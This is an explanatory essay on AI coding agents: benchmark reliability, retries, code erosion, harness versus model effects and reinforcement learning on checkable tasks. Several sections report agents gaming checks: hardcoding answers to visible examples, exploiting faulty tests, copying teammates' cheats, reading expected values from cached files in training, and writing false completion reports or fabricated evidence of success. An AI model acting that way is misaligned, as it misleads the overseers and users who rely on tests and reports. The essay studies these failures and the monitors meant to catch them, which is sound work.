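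Those two models differ in many other ways, so Chen and colleagues also changed the instructions for four models, encouraging some to write test files and discouraging others. The agents changed their behaviour on 37% to 93% of tasks, but the number of tasks solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, which could be chance. The test files contained more statements that print a value than statements that check one, so the agents seem to have used them largely to see what the program was doing. These results don't show that checking is useless, because an agent can also check its work by running the project's existing tests or trying something quickly without saving a test file.

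Other errors appear only in production, when real people use the software. The sports clubs' database may contain events imported years ago in another format, and a search that is instant with three sample clubs may take a minute with thousands. Test data also goes out of date. jeremytian's blog post *A Data-Driven Explanation* gives the example of a customer asking how many flights they took in the last seven days. The correct answer changes daily, so replaying the question later requires a copy of the database as it was when the customer asked.

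Finally, an agent may keep repairing the wrong thing. In the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, half of the decisive mistakes had happened by step 7, but the first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16. In one run, a command to enter the project's folder failed without an error message at step 2. The agent then built an entire website in the wrong folder and detected the mistake at step 23, when it tried to save the work to the repository.

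Once a run could no longer succeed, the agent stopped promptly only 18% of the time. In 24% of failed runs it mainly pursued a wrong diagnosis, and in 15% it mainly repeated the same approach. These two behaviors accounted for 68% of all wasted steps. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts, so a harness could reasonably prompt an agent to reconsider its diagnosis after about ten steps.

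An agent may ignore a correction. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that detects misbehaving coding agents and sends them corrections. In a sample of recoveries, the most common kind was escaping an endless loop (39%), and reminding the agent of its original task with an updated plan worked in 26%. When an agent didn't recover, the most common reason was that it ignored the correction (37%).

*SWE-Trail* (2026) describes an agent getting past a repeated mistake. In five attempts to fix a bug in schemars, a library for the Rust programming language, the agent made the same one-line edit without testing it, and all five failed. The researchers then watched for this pattern in five new attempts. When it appeared, they had the agent propose eight possible next actions, without showing it the earlier failures. In the one attempt the paper follows, the proposals included running the two relevant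 test suites, and the results led to a working fix. Four of the five new attempts succeeded.

### At least once, or every time

If attempts fail for reasons that vary from run to run, an agent can simply try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Then in k attempts:

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

P(all succeed) = p^k

If an agent has a 40% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%, and the chance that all five succeed is 0.4^5, or about 1%. Researchers call these measures pass@k and pass^k, and jeremytian describes them as an agent's ceiling and floor. Pass@k matters to a developer who reads five proposed fixes and merges the best one, while a company that lets an agent handle similar bugs every day with little supervision needs a high pass^k.

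The two measures are much closer together on real tasks, because some tasks are harder for an agent than others. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The table compares two of their results with what the formulas give when every task has the same chance of success.

| | One attempt | At least one of five | All five |
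|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2, measured | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| Same average, all tasks equally hard | 63.5% | 99.4% | 10.3% |
| DeepSWE-preview, measured | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Same average, all tasks equally hard | 34.4% | 87.9% | 0.5% |

Across five attempts at each task, Devstral-2 solves about half of the tasks every time and never solves about a quarter. Its results vary between attempts on only the remaining 27%. Retrying therefore helps much less than the formula predicts, but the agent is also far more consistent. The same was true in 2024, when Yang and colleagues found that SWE-agent solved 18% of the SWE-bench Lite tasks in one run and 33% at least once in six runs.

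The luck comes partly from the randomness with which models normally pick each token. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs usually diverge within the first few percent of the text, after which the agent may follow a completely different strategy. Turning the randomness off didn't make the runs identical, because the computers that run large models also introduce tiny differences.

Newer agents can be very consistent on familiar work. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.1 three times on each of 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites. The agent succeeded in 58 of the 63 runs and solved 20 tasks at least once, so it solved 18 or 19 of them every time. On the more varied work in *SWE Atlas* (2026), scores were two to three times lower when agents had to succeed in all three attempts than when one success was enough. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a mid-range model,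 GLM-5.1, five times with identical settings. The model passed the formal checks on 15 of 32 test points in every run, failed one in every run, and had mixed results on the other 16.

These measures treat an attempt as a pass or a failure, but successful attempts can differ in quality. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had agents improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late, and ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times. They scored each result on a million flights the agents never saw, measuring the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The original program scored 0.715. The typical run-to-run standard deviation was 0.0107, more than the 0.0095 difference between the average scores of the best and worst pairings. Someone comparing two pairings on three runs each would have ranked the weaker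 one higher 28% to 44% of the time.

### Choosing one attempt

To benefit from several attempts, a user needs a way to choose the right one, and models are worse at choosing solutions than at producing them. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested several ways for agents to choose among their own attempts, and all of them had success rates below the share of tasks where at least one attempt was correct. GPT-5 sometimes rejected correct work even when judging a single attempt. In *Klear-AgentForge* (2025), using a language model to choose worked fairly well with two candidates on a tool-use benchmark, but got worse as the number of candidates grew.

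Taking a vote doesn't solve this, because several attempts can converge on the same plausible but wrong fix, as *EGSS* (2026) notes. Adding a day to the calendar date is the kind of fix that might win a vote. *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (2026) compares the model's internal activity as it processes each patch, instead of comparing the text. But its method still submits the patch that agrees most with the others, so a popular mistake could presumably win there too.

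Reliably choosing the best of several attempts could greatly increase the number of tasks solved. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved 33 of 95 tasks to a standard that included code quality. All three models solved 13 of the same tasks, and together they solved 55. With one attempt from each model, a perfect selector would therefore have scored 58% instead of 35%. That gain of 23 points is much larger than the gap of about four points between these models and the best model of the previous generation.

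Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka raised the median score on hidden flights by 0.0081 by keeping the best of three attempts, judged on flights the agent could see. But they first had to discard attempts that had broken the task's rules about data. Only 10 of the 312 runs had done so, but these included the seven with the highest scores. At that rate, a batch of ten attempts has about a 28% chance of including at least one that broke the rules. Someone who keeps the highest-scoring attempt without checking whether it followed the rules will therefore end up with illegitimate work more often as the number of attempts grows.

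Even the legitimate gains were partly specific to the test. On flights from a later year, the improved programs kept only a third of their advantage over the original.

Retrying is still easier in coding than in most fields, because an agent can usually work on a copy of the code and discard it if the attempt fails. By contrast, as jeremytian points out, nobody can process a customer's refund four times and keep the best result.

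### Work that only looks finished

An agent can fit its work to whatever it can see of a test. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) measured how far this goes. It gave coding agents 25 tasks that a customer might commission: building a new agent, adding features to an existing one, or raising an agent's score on a benchmark. For the first two kinds, the coding agent received a written requirement and two example cases to practise on. *AgentSWE* then tested the finished work on six hidden cases, which also covered parts of the requirement that the examples left out.

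The best average score was 19.1 out of 100 for building new agents and 31.6 for adding features. Eleven of the newly built agents scored at least 90 on the visible examples but averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One of them had the answers to its two examples written into its code. The requirement stated everything the hidden cases tested, but the coding agents didn't use that information.

Many of the products also had code that looked complete but did little when run. In 58% of the hidden tests the researchers traced for newly built agents, the program didn't produce a valid result, mostly because it crashed or ran out of time. Some failures were silent. One modified documentation tool started normally and reported that it had finished, but it left four of its five required kinds of output empty every time.

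The coding agents' own reports weren't dependable either. Wang and colleagues compared the final reports with the evidence and found that 6 of 42 reports on new agents and 3 of 19 on benchmark tasks contained false claims of completion. No report where an agent admitted a partial failure was wrong. An agent's admission of failure may therefore be better evidence than its claim of success. This fits the SWE-CoWork results, where Opus 5.5 sometimes reported unfinished requirements as done. Zhao and colleagues also found that the 2025 models fabricated evidence of success in 26% of failed runs, usually starting at about the point where the run could no longer be saved. The fabrication was therefore mostly a result of failure and not its cause.

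These scores are somewhat uncertain because most come from one build per task and a language model did much of the grading. Scores could vary widely between builds, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 on three attempts at the same feature. The main comparison also didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, and the agents being built are unusually hard to test because they behave a little differently on every run. But the gap between 90 on the examples and 10 on the hidden cases is too large for these problems to explain.

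Telling the agent to test more thoroughly didn't help much. On two tasks, Wang and colleagues added an instruction to write extra test cases and run the product from start to finish. The average rose from 39.2 to 48.9 on one task, which was within the normal variation, and barely changed on the other.

### Code that gets worse with each request

A change can pass every test and still make the next change harder, as Mowshowitz worried in 2024. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having agents repeatedly extend their own programs, across 36 problems with 196 stages in total. At each stage, the agent gets only the new requirements and its own earlier code, and it never sees the tests. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python code, then has to make it support other languages, then search by code structure, then fix what it finds. An agent that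 wrote Python's rules into every part of the tool at the start has to rewrite much of it.

Besides correctness, the benchmark measures verbosity and erosion. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), a count of the independent routes through a function, which grows with every decision the function makes. Each function f gets a weight:

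mass(f) = CC(f) × √(lines of code in f)

Erosion is then the combined mass of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of the whole program. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, and eight functions that each have a complexity of 4 and 25 lines. The large function has a mass of 160 and the small ones 20 each, so erosion is 50%. If the agent keeps adding cases to the large function instead of writing new small ones, erosion rises.

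Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. In one program that Opus 4.7 wrote, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 Python repositories written mostly by people. Erosion averaged 0.34 in those repositories and 0.68 in the agents' code, and it rose in only 53% of the repositories. Agents told to avoid common kinds of bad code started with cleaner code, but in most cases it still got worse.

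No agent passed all the stages of any problem. The best agent in the paper, GPT-5.5, passed 14.8% of the stages. The scoring is harsh because an unfixed early bug makes the agent fail every later stage, and the hidden tests include cases that the requirements don't spell out. When only the tests for the newest requirements were counted, GPT-5.5 passed 28%.

Newer models have improved the style of the code more than its correctness. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, GPT-6 Astra passed 16.3% of the stages, Opus 5.5 14.3% and Fable 5.1 13.3%. Astra's verbosity at its highest listed effort was 0.16, slightly below the 0.19 average of the human repositories, so the complaint that agents write bloated code may be becoming outdated. But its erosion was still 0.56. Extra effort can make code cleaner without making it more correct. Raising Opus 5.5 from medium to very high effort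 lowered erosion from 0.70 to 0.50 and quadrupled the cost, while the share of stages passed fell slightly.

### Cheating on tests

Some agents pass a check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking. Cheating makes an agent unreliable because a passing test no longer shows that the program works. It also defeats any system that picks the attempt with the best test results. The problem is common enough to distort benchmarks. In an earlier version of Senior SWE-Bench, Ehrenberg left out 12 of the 100 tasks because at least one leading model had successfully cheated on them.

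*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reported how cheating spreads between agents. Agents in the experiments solved programming problems that included one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating, so an honest agent had to accept the failure or report the test. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of those who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

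Agents also cheated when they worked alone. When Vaid told solo agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record and no such message. Many harnesses give agents roughly this message, so their designers might want to add that reporting a bad test is also acceptable.

The model matters a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it had seen an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model Vaid tested became much more likely to cheat. This difference may not hold in other settings. Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The percentages would also probably be lower in ordinary work, where an honest agent can usually pass the tests. But faulty tests appear even in well-known benchmarks, and presumably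 in company code too.

Catching a cheat doesn't stop it from spreading. Vaid added an AI reviewer that approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labeled "rejected". A harness should therefore probably hide rejected work from other agents. Early warnings worked better. When one team member cheated, 61 of 80 others followed, but only 12 did after an honest agent had posted a warning about the faulty test, and 2 after a second warning. A warning that came after the cheat had been accepted into the record was much less effective, and 82% still cheated.

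Handing the work to a new agent also reduces cheating. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on their next problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for other agents. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%.

### Better checks

Optimists reply that all of these are failures of checking, and that checks can improve. The evidence partly supports this. Tests hidden from the agent exposed the overfitting in AgentSWE because the agent couldn't fit its work to them, and a company could do the same by keeping some acceptance tests outside the sandbox. But somebody has to write those tests from the requirement. If another agent writes them, the low accuracy that REAgent measured becomes a problem again, though newer models may well do better.

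A separate reviewing agent has the advantage of not having written the code, and Vaid's reviewer shows that this can work well when the fault is visible in the code. Reviewers do much worse when they only read the code. In AgentSWE, a model reviewed the source code of the newly built agents without running it. Excluding the weakest coding agent's products, the average review score was 44.2 for products that had scored zero and 45.8 for the others, so the reviews were almost useless for telling which ones worked.

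Monitoring an agent as it works is also difficult. Zhao and colleagues had a second model read partial runs and judge whether each was already unrecoverable. When it flagged a run, it was right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18% of the unrecoverable runs, or 29% when it was also given the task's requirements. A reviewer therefore needs the customer's requirements and a machine on which to run the result.

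Formal proof is the strictest check available. The developer states a property in mathematical language, such as "an all-day event always appears on its stored date", and a proof-checking program verifies every step of an argument that the code has this property. Unlike a test, which covers a few inputs, a proof covers every input the statement allows. This has worked well for software written by people. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah fed random programs to C compilers and found bugs in every one they tried. In CompCert, a compiler whose core comes with a machine-checked proof, they found bugs only in the unproved parts.

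AgentSWE offers weak evidence that coding agents also benefit from such checkers. Two of the three best results for newly built agents, 66.7 and 63.0, were on a task to build an agent that writes formal proofs, where a checker always gives a definite answer. But the other three coding agents scored 16.5 or less on the same task.

A proof also can't correct a wrong statement of what people want. Before anyone could prove the calendar correct, somebody would have to decide that an all-day event belongs to a date rather than a moment in time, and the secretary's two-sentence report doesn't include that distinction.

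## How much of the improvement came from the model

Sceptics in March 2024 thought Devin had an impressive interface around a model that wasn't good enough. Agents have improved greatly since then, but their harnesses have changed too, so the improvement alone doesn't prove that the model was the problem. To help separate the causes, researchers can test different models in one harness, or one model in different harnesses, and see which change affects the results more.

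### Copying Devin

Devin's interface was easy to copy. According to Neubig's *One Year of OpenHands*, two developers of the Qwen language models started an open-source imitation called OpenDevin on 12 March 2024, the day Cognition announced Devin. Within weeks the project had a similar chat window, terminal, editor and browser view. It later became OpenHands, and more than 188 people had contributed to it by the time Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) described the system in *OpenHands*.

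Devin held a clear lead on SWE-bench for about three weeks. Its advertised score of 13.86% came from fixing 79 of 570 issues, a random quarter of the benchmark, according to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024). In early April, researchers at Princeton released SWE-agent, which used GPT-4 Turbo, a model anyone could pay to use. The Decoder's *Open-source AI agent SWE-agent nips at the heels of Cognition AI* reported SWE-agent's score as 12.29%, and Yang and colleagues' later paper reported 12.47%, or 286 of all 2,294 issues.

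Devin was tested on only 570 issues, so its score has a margin of error of nearly three points either way, and the gap of 1.4 points could easily be luck. The conditions also differed. Devin had up to 45 minutes per issue and could use the internet (Cognition inspected the successful runs by hand to make sure it hadn't looked up the answers), while SWE-agent had a budget of $4. Still, a university team had roughly matched Devin with a public model and a small harness, and to that extent the complaint that Devin repackaged existing capabilities was fair.

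But the same results count against the idea that only the model mattered. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo in three ways:

| How GPT-4 Turbo worked | All 2,294 issues | Lite subset of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote one fix, given files chosen by matching words | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| Used an ordinary Linux shell | not tested | 11.0% |
| Used SWE-agent's special commands | 12.5% | 18.0% |

The model stayed the same, but its score on the full benchmark rose almost tenfold. Most of the gain on the smaller set came from letting it run commands and see the results. So in early 2024 existing models had abilities they couldn't use in a chat window, and building a decent harness was a real advance.

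The advance was also limited, since both agents still failed on about seven issues in eight. In a separate experiment, Cognition gave Devin the tests it would be graded on, and it still solved only 23% of a sample of 100 issues. One of those tests required an error message with exact wording that nobody could have guessed from the issue, so the tests supplied missing requirements as well as a way to check the work.

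A harness also did little to help a weak model. The Princeton team tried Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder in SWE-agent and found the results too poor to pursue. Claude 3 Opus, the other leading model they tested, solved 10.5% of the full benchmark.

### One harness with different models

In an early comparison of this kind, Wang and colleagues ran the same OpenHands agent on the Lite subset with three models from mid-2024. It solved 22.0% of the issues with GPT-4o and 26.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the much cheaper GPT-4o mini, it solved only 6.3% or 7.0% (the paper's tables give different figures). The instructions and tools were identical, so the interface would have looked equally competent with any of the three models.

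Newer models made a larger difference. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* collected scores on SWE-bench Verified. Mini-SWE-agent, the harness with a core of about 100 lines, scored 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. A version of SWE-agent with extra tools scored 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% with Claude Opus 4.

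GPT-4o's collected scores on the same benchmark range from 23.2% in SWE-agent to 38.8% in Agentless, which takes every bug through a fixed sequence of steps. Choosing the better system therefore gained about 16 points. Opus 4.5, in one of the simplest harnesses available, scored 38 points higher than GPT-4o did in Agentless.

The scores come from different teams, and newer models may have seen some of the published fixes during training, so the 38-point difference probably overstates the change in ability slightly. But nobody has found a harness that gets GPT-4o anywhere near 77%. The best evidence for the sceptics' claim is that a tiny program could become a strong agent when someone switched the model it called.

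### New models inside Devin

Cognition ran its own comparison in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, its first models to reason at length before answering. Cognition's *A review of OpenAI's o1 and how we evaluate coding agents* (2024) describes how engineers replaced GPT-4o with the new models in several subsystems of a simplified agent called Devin-Base. They couldn't use the production version for a clean test because it depended on models that Cognition had trained further on its own data.

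Cognition measured the result on cognition-golden, an internal benchmark modelled on customers' requests, including their typos. Some tasks include a simulated user who answers questions or adds a requirement late. In one task, Devin must build a dashboard from a live stream of data. A second agent then logs in through a browser and checks, among other things, that the page has more than five graphs and that a power gauge reads within 10% of 170 kilowatts. Cognition averages the scores over several attempts and several gradings.

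The o1 models brought what Cognition called "significant performance improvements". O1-preview more often backtracked and found the cause of a problem instead of treating its symptoms. In one task, for example, the error message mentions only a software package called emoji. The solution is to install an older version of that package, but the explanation is on a different library's web page. Devin often went wrong with GPT-4o but consistently found the answer with o1-preview.

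The production version of Devin was still Cognition's best agent, at 74.2%. That suggests the extra training had helped a great deal, though the production harness was also more elaborate. o1 also needed different prompting from earlier models. Telling earlier models to think out loud had helped them, but o1 often did better when asked for only the final answer, and repeating instructions made it worse.

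Cognition later named other models as turning points. In an Anthropic interview, Scott Wu said that Claude Sonnet 3.6, the informal name for an October 2024 update, brought the biggest jump Cognition had seen on its tests. He said Cognition's engineers then merged 3.5 times as many pull requests a week. Merged pull requests are better evidence than a benchmark, but Wu didn't say whether the harness or the number of engineers had also changed.

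In September 2025, Cognition rebuilt Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reported that the new version was twice as fast and 12% better on its Junior Developer Evals. The model and the rest of Devin changed together, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the model.

In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), Cognition's research head, Silas Alberti, describes Claude Fable 5 as a similar step. The previous Opus model scored about 10% on the hardest part of FrontierCode, Cognition's benchmark of whether a maintainer would accept a change, and Fable 5 scored about 30%. Alberti's team first suspected a bug. He also said that earlier agents stayed on task for minutes or perhaps an hour, but Fable 5 once worked usefully for eight hours while he slept.

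The same article says Cognition bet from the start on agents that run in the cloud for hours, and that for its first year "the models weren't there yet". This nearly concedes the sceptics' point. However, the article appears on the website of the company that sells the better models, so its emphasis on the model is unsurprising.

### Training on tasks that a computer can check

A model that has only learned to continue text has seen a great many finished programs, but far fewer records of somebody trying something, reading the error and trying again. Companies now give models this practice through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. For software, the process goes roughly like this:

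1. Developers collect repositories and install each one in a sandbox where its tests run. They look for past bug fixes that came with a test that failed before the fix and passed after it.
2. They restore the code as it was before the fix, give the model the issue, and let it make several separate attempts in a harness.
3. They run the tests on each attempt. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if any fail.
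4. They adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actions in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.
5. They repeat this with thousands of other issues.

A common way to do step 4 compares each attempt with the average for the same issue. If r is an attempt's reward and r̄ is the average reward, the attempt's advantage is

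A = r − r̄

Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The average is 0.25, so each passing attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one −0.25. Training makes every action in a passing attempt more likely and every action in a failing attempt less likely, with a stronger effect when the advantage is further from zero. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the issue.

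A model therefore has to succeed sometimes before it can improve. In eight attempts, a model that solves an issue one time in eight has about a 66% chance of succeeding at least once, while one that solves it one time in a thousand has less than a 1% chance. In his May 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sholto Douglas said that older game-playing systems spent a long time learning nothing because they started with no idea what to do. Language models skip much of that stage because their earlier training taught them to solve some tasks. This probably helps explain why the method worked for coding only after the models had become fairly good at it.

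Agentica and Together AI released DeepSWE in July 2025 with public code, data and weights, so outsiders can inspect how it was trained. They took Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, and trained it on about 4,500 software tasks using only reinforcement learning, for six days on 64 high-end chips. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt per issue, rose from 23% to 42%. The trained model averaged 34.4% in runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, so the size of the gain depends on the set-up. But even 34.4% is a large improvement over 23% for a model of the same size.

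Cognition trains its own models in a similar way. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reports that Cognition greatly increased the number of practice environments and that results kept improving with more training steps. Aigazine reports that SWE-1.6 scored 51.7% on SWE-Bench Pro, against 40.1% for SWE-1.5. However, Cognition's engineers found that in everyday use the new model thought for too long and checked its work excessively. Those habits may well earn rewards on hard benchmark problems, where the only drawback of an extra check is the time it takes.

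Douglas said that in the year before May 2025, reinforcement learning in language models had "finally worked". With the right feedback, he said, it could produce the performance and reliability of a human expert. He thought people had shown this conclusively only in competitive programming and mathematics, and that long-running agents were taking their "first stumbling steps".

Dwarkesh Patel then raised research from Tsinghua University suggesting that this training adds less than it seems to. With enough tries, the original model can answer questions as well as the trained one, so training may only make good answers more frequent. Douglas replied that the experiments probably used far too little computing power to settle the question, and that through reinforcement learning, chess and Go programs had learned things no human knew.

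The sceptical reading would still be quite good news for agents, because an agent becomes more reliable when it usually succeeds at tasks it used to manage only occasionally. Trenton Bricken made this connection in the same episode.

### What a test can't reward

Software suits the method because checking code is quick and takes little human effort. A program either compiles or doesn't, and a test suite can grade thousands of attempts without a human reading any of them. Earlier training relied on people choosing the better of two answers, and Douglas said people judge answers poorly, partly because they tend to favour longer ones. He thought AI would help win a Nobel Prize before it wrote a Pulitzer-winning novel, since scientific work has more stages at which somebody can check the result.

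A good design is more like the novel. Suppose a developer turns the sports clubs' calendar bug into a training task with one test, set in Chicago. An attempt earns a reward of 1 whether it separates all-day events from evening matches, adds a day to every all-day date, or rewrites the whole date system in 900 lines, so training makes all three more likely. A second test, set in Berlin, would penalise the attempt that adds a day, because its dates would be wrong there. Neither test measures how hard the code will be to change next year.

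It may take months to learn whether a design was good, and by then many other changes have affected the outcome. Even within one attempt, the reward is a single 0 or 1 for hundreds of actions, so training on a successful attempt reinforces its pointless searches along with its good decisions. Douglas pointed out that a model would learn faster from more detailed feedback, but people would have to produce it, and a company has to weigh their wages against the cost of more computing power.

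Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued that this is a deeper limit. Companies were paying for practice environments to teach models one skill after another, including browsing the web and using Excel. But much of a job depends on judgement and context that people pick up as they work. He gave the example of a biologist who decides whether a dot on a slide is a certain kind of cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily learn that, but Patel objected that it would need new training for the way each laboratory prepares its slides. Software teams differ in similar ways, and nobody will build a training set for one club's export program.

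Patel's argument is weaker for habits that many projects share. Developers can reward a model for short functions or clean changes, or have another model grade the design, although the trained model may then learn to produce whatever the grader scores highly rather than good design. Fable 5's jump on FrontierCode suggests that judgement about code has improved too, though from a low base. The model still failed about 70% of the hardest tasks.

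Tests can also reward cheating. Douglas said that models in training sometimes found the expected values in cached files and copied them into their answers. If such an attempt passes, the training update makes the model more likely to cheat again.

### How much the harness matters now

By late 2026 there were enough agents to estimate the contribution of each part. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, adapted a method that exam designers use to separate the ability of students from the difficulty of questions. If P is the chance that an agent solves a task, then

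ln(P / (1 − P)) = model + harness + pairing − difficulty

An agent has a 50% chance of solving a task when the three parts of its ability add up to the task's difficulty, and one more unit of ability raises that to 73%. The pairing term covers anything specific to one combination, including luck. Bulut then calculated how much of the variation in ability between agents came from each part.

| Submissions analysed | Model | Harness | Pairing |
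|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 that overlap | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The first row is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one harness, so the data can't separate the model's effect from the harness's. The second row includes only models and harnesses that appeared in at least two combinations. Because this group is small, the harness's true share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%. The Terminal-Bench estimate is more precise, with a range of 4% to 14%.

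These shares depend on what people submitted. The leaderboards mix weak and strong models, which increases the model's share. Every entry already has a working harness, so the shares don't mean that a model could do 88% of the job without one.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) used the same SWE-bench leaderboard and found that scores varied more with the harness than with the model. The best and worst scores were typically 15.6 points apart for one model in several harnesses and 12.0 points apart for one harness with several models. Many harnesses had run only a few models, probably from about the same period, so this comparison misses much of the progress between model generations. The leaderboard's labels also hide changes to the agent or model. The software company EPAM submitted its agent three times with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 issues.

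A controlled experiment avoids most of these problems. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven recent models in three harnesses, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, repeating a run changed the pass-or-fail result on 13% of tasks. Switching the harness also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%.

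The choice between Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode hardly mattered for Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model the researchers tested in all three. It solved 36 or 37 of the 45 tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On 391 easier tasks, Claude Code was about two points ahead of the others, which could be chance. With the slightly older Opus 5, the researchers separately tested Claude Code without its editing tools, without its shell, and in a version from a year earlier. Each result was within one task of the normal version's.

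*SWE-Bench Pro V2* supports the same conclusion with a different set of tasks. Across three models and three harnesses, the choice of task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. The models were fairly close in strength, which may be why the model's share was so small.

Some combinations of model and harness still perform badly. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on Liu and Han's larger task set, apparently because it didn't prompt the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks. A company that chooses a harness based on someone else's results with a different model could easily choose the wrong one.

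Harnesses also differ in cost. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per task in Claude Code as in OpenCode, without a detectable gain in success. With Opus 5.5, however, the three harnesses cost within 10% of each other. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports a fortyfold range in tokens per solved task in 300 trials on command-line tasks, while success rates with the same model differed by at most 8 points.

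Outside ordinary bug fixing, the harness can matter more. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely model rankings agree across different harnesses, where values near 1 mean close agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results from published code, but only 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark, with a wide margin of error.

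Training may also make a model dependent on one harness. Some companies now train their models in the same harness that customers use. Liu and Han cite research in which models trained on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another. In *SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark for finding security flaws, Kimi-K2.6 scored 16.7% in its maker's harness and 3.7% in a neutral one, and Qwen3.7-Max scored 13.3% and 0%. These are only two models, and others are less affected by a change of harness. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks in DeepSeek's own harness, and between 19 and 23 in the other three.

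## What benchmark scores show

Nearly every comparison of agents has used SWE-bench or a benchmark derived from it. The agent has to fix bugs that real users reported, and it succeeds if its fix passes a test suite. People have often misread the scores, starting with Devin's.

### How SWE-bench grades a fix

Researchers built SWE-bench in 2023 from 2,294 issues in popular open-source Python projects. Each task comes from a merged pull request, which had to resolve an issue and include a test that failed before the change and passed after it. According to Cognition's technical report, the benchmark splits each pull request into the change to the program and the change to the tests. Both are hidden from the system, which gets only the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix.

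Once the system has finished, the grading program adds the developers' tests to the project and runs two groups of them. Fail-to-pass tests, which failed on the old code, check whether the bug is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests, which already passed, check whether the change has broken anything. The system gets credit only if every test in both groups passes.

If the invented calendar bug became a task with only a Chicago test, the wrong fix that adds a day would get full credit. The grading can also be too strict. If the developers moved the date logic into a new function, `event_day`, and their test called it by name, an agent that fixed the calendar correctly but chose another name would get no credit. Both kinds of error occur in the real benchmark.

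### What Devin's 13.86% meant

Cognition gave Devin the issue, a standard instruction and a working Python installation. It removed all later changes from the project's history so that Devin couldn't find the fix there, and after each run it restored the test files in case Devin had altered them.

Devin scored 13.86%, about seven times the previous best "unassisted" score of 1.96%. Anthropic's Claude 2 achieved that earlier score using files that a separate search program had picked. It reached 4.80% in the "assisted" version, where it received the exact files it needed to edit. Devin had to find the files itself, so the unassisted score is the fairer comparison. But Claude 2 wrote a single answer without running anything, and SWE-agent's results suggest that this difference accounts for much of the gap. Devin's own runs fit this explanation, since 72% of the successful ones took more than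 ten minutes.

The figure is Devin's success rate on a benchmark, not the share of Upwork jobs it could do, which is how Mowshowitz first read it. A freelance client may change their mind, and a freelance job has no hidden tests to settle whether the work is finished, so neither success rate would be much help in predicting the other.

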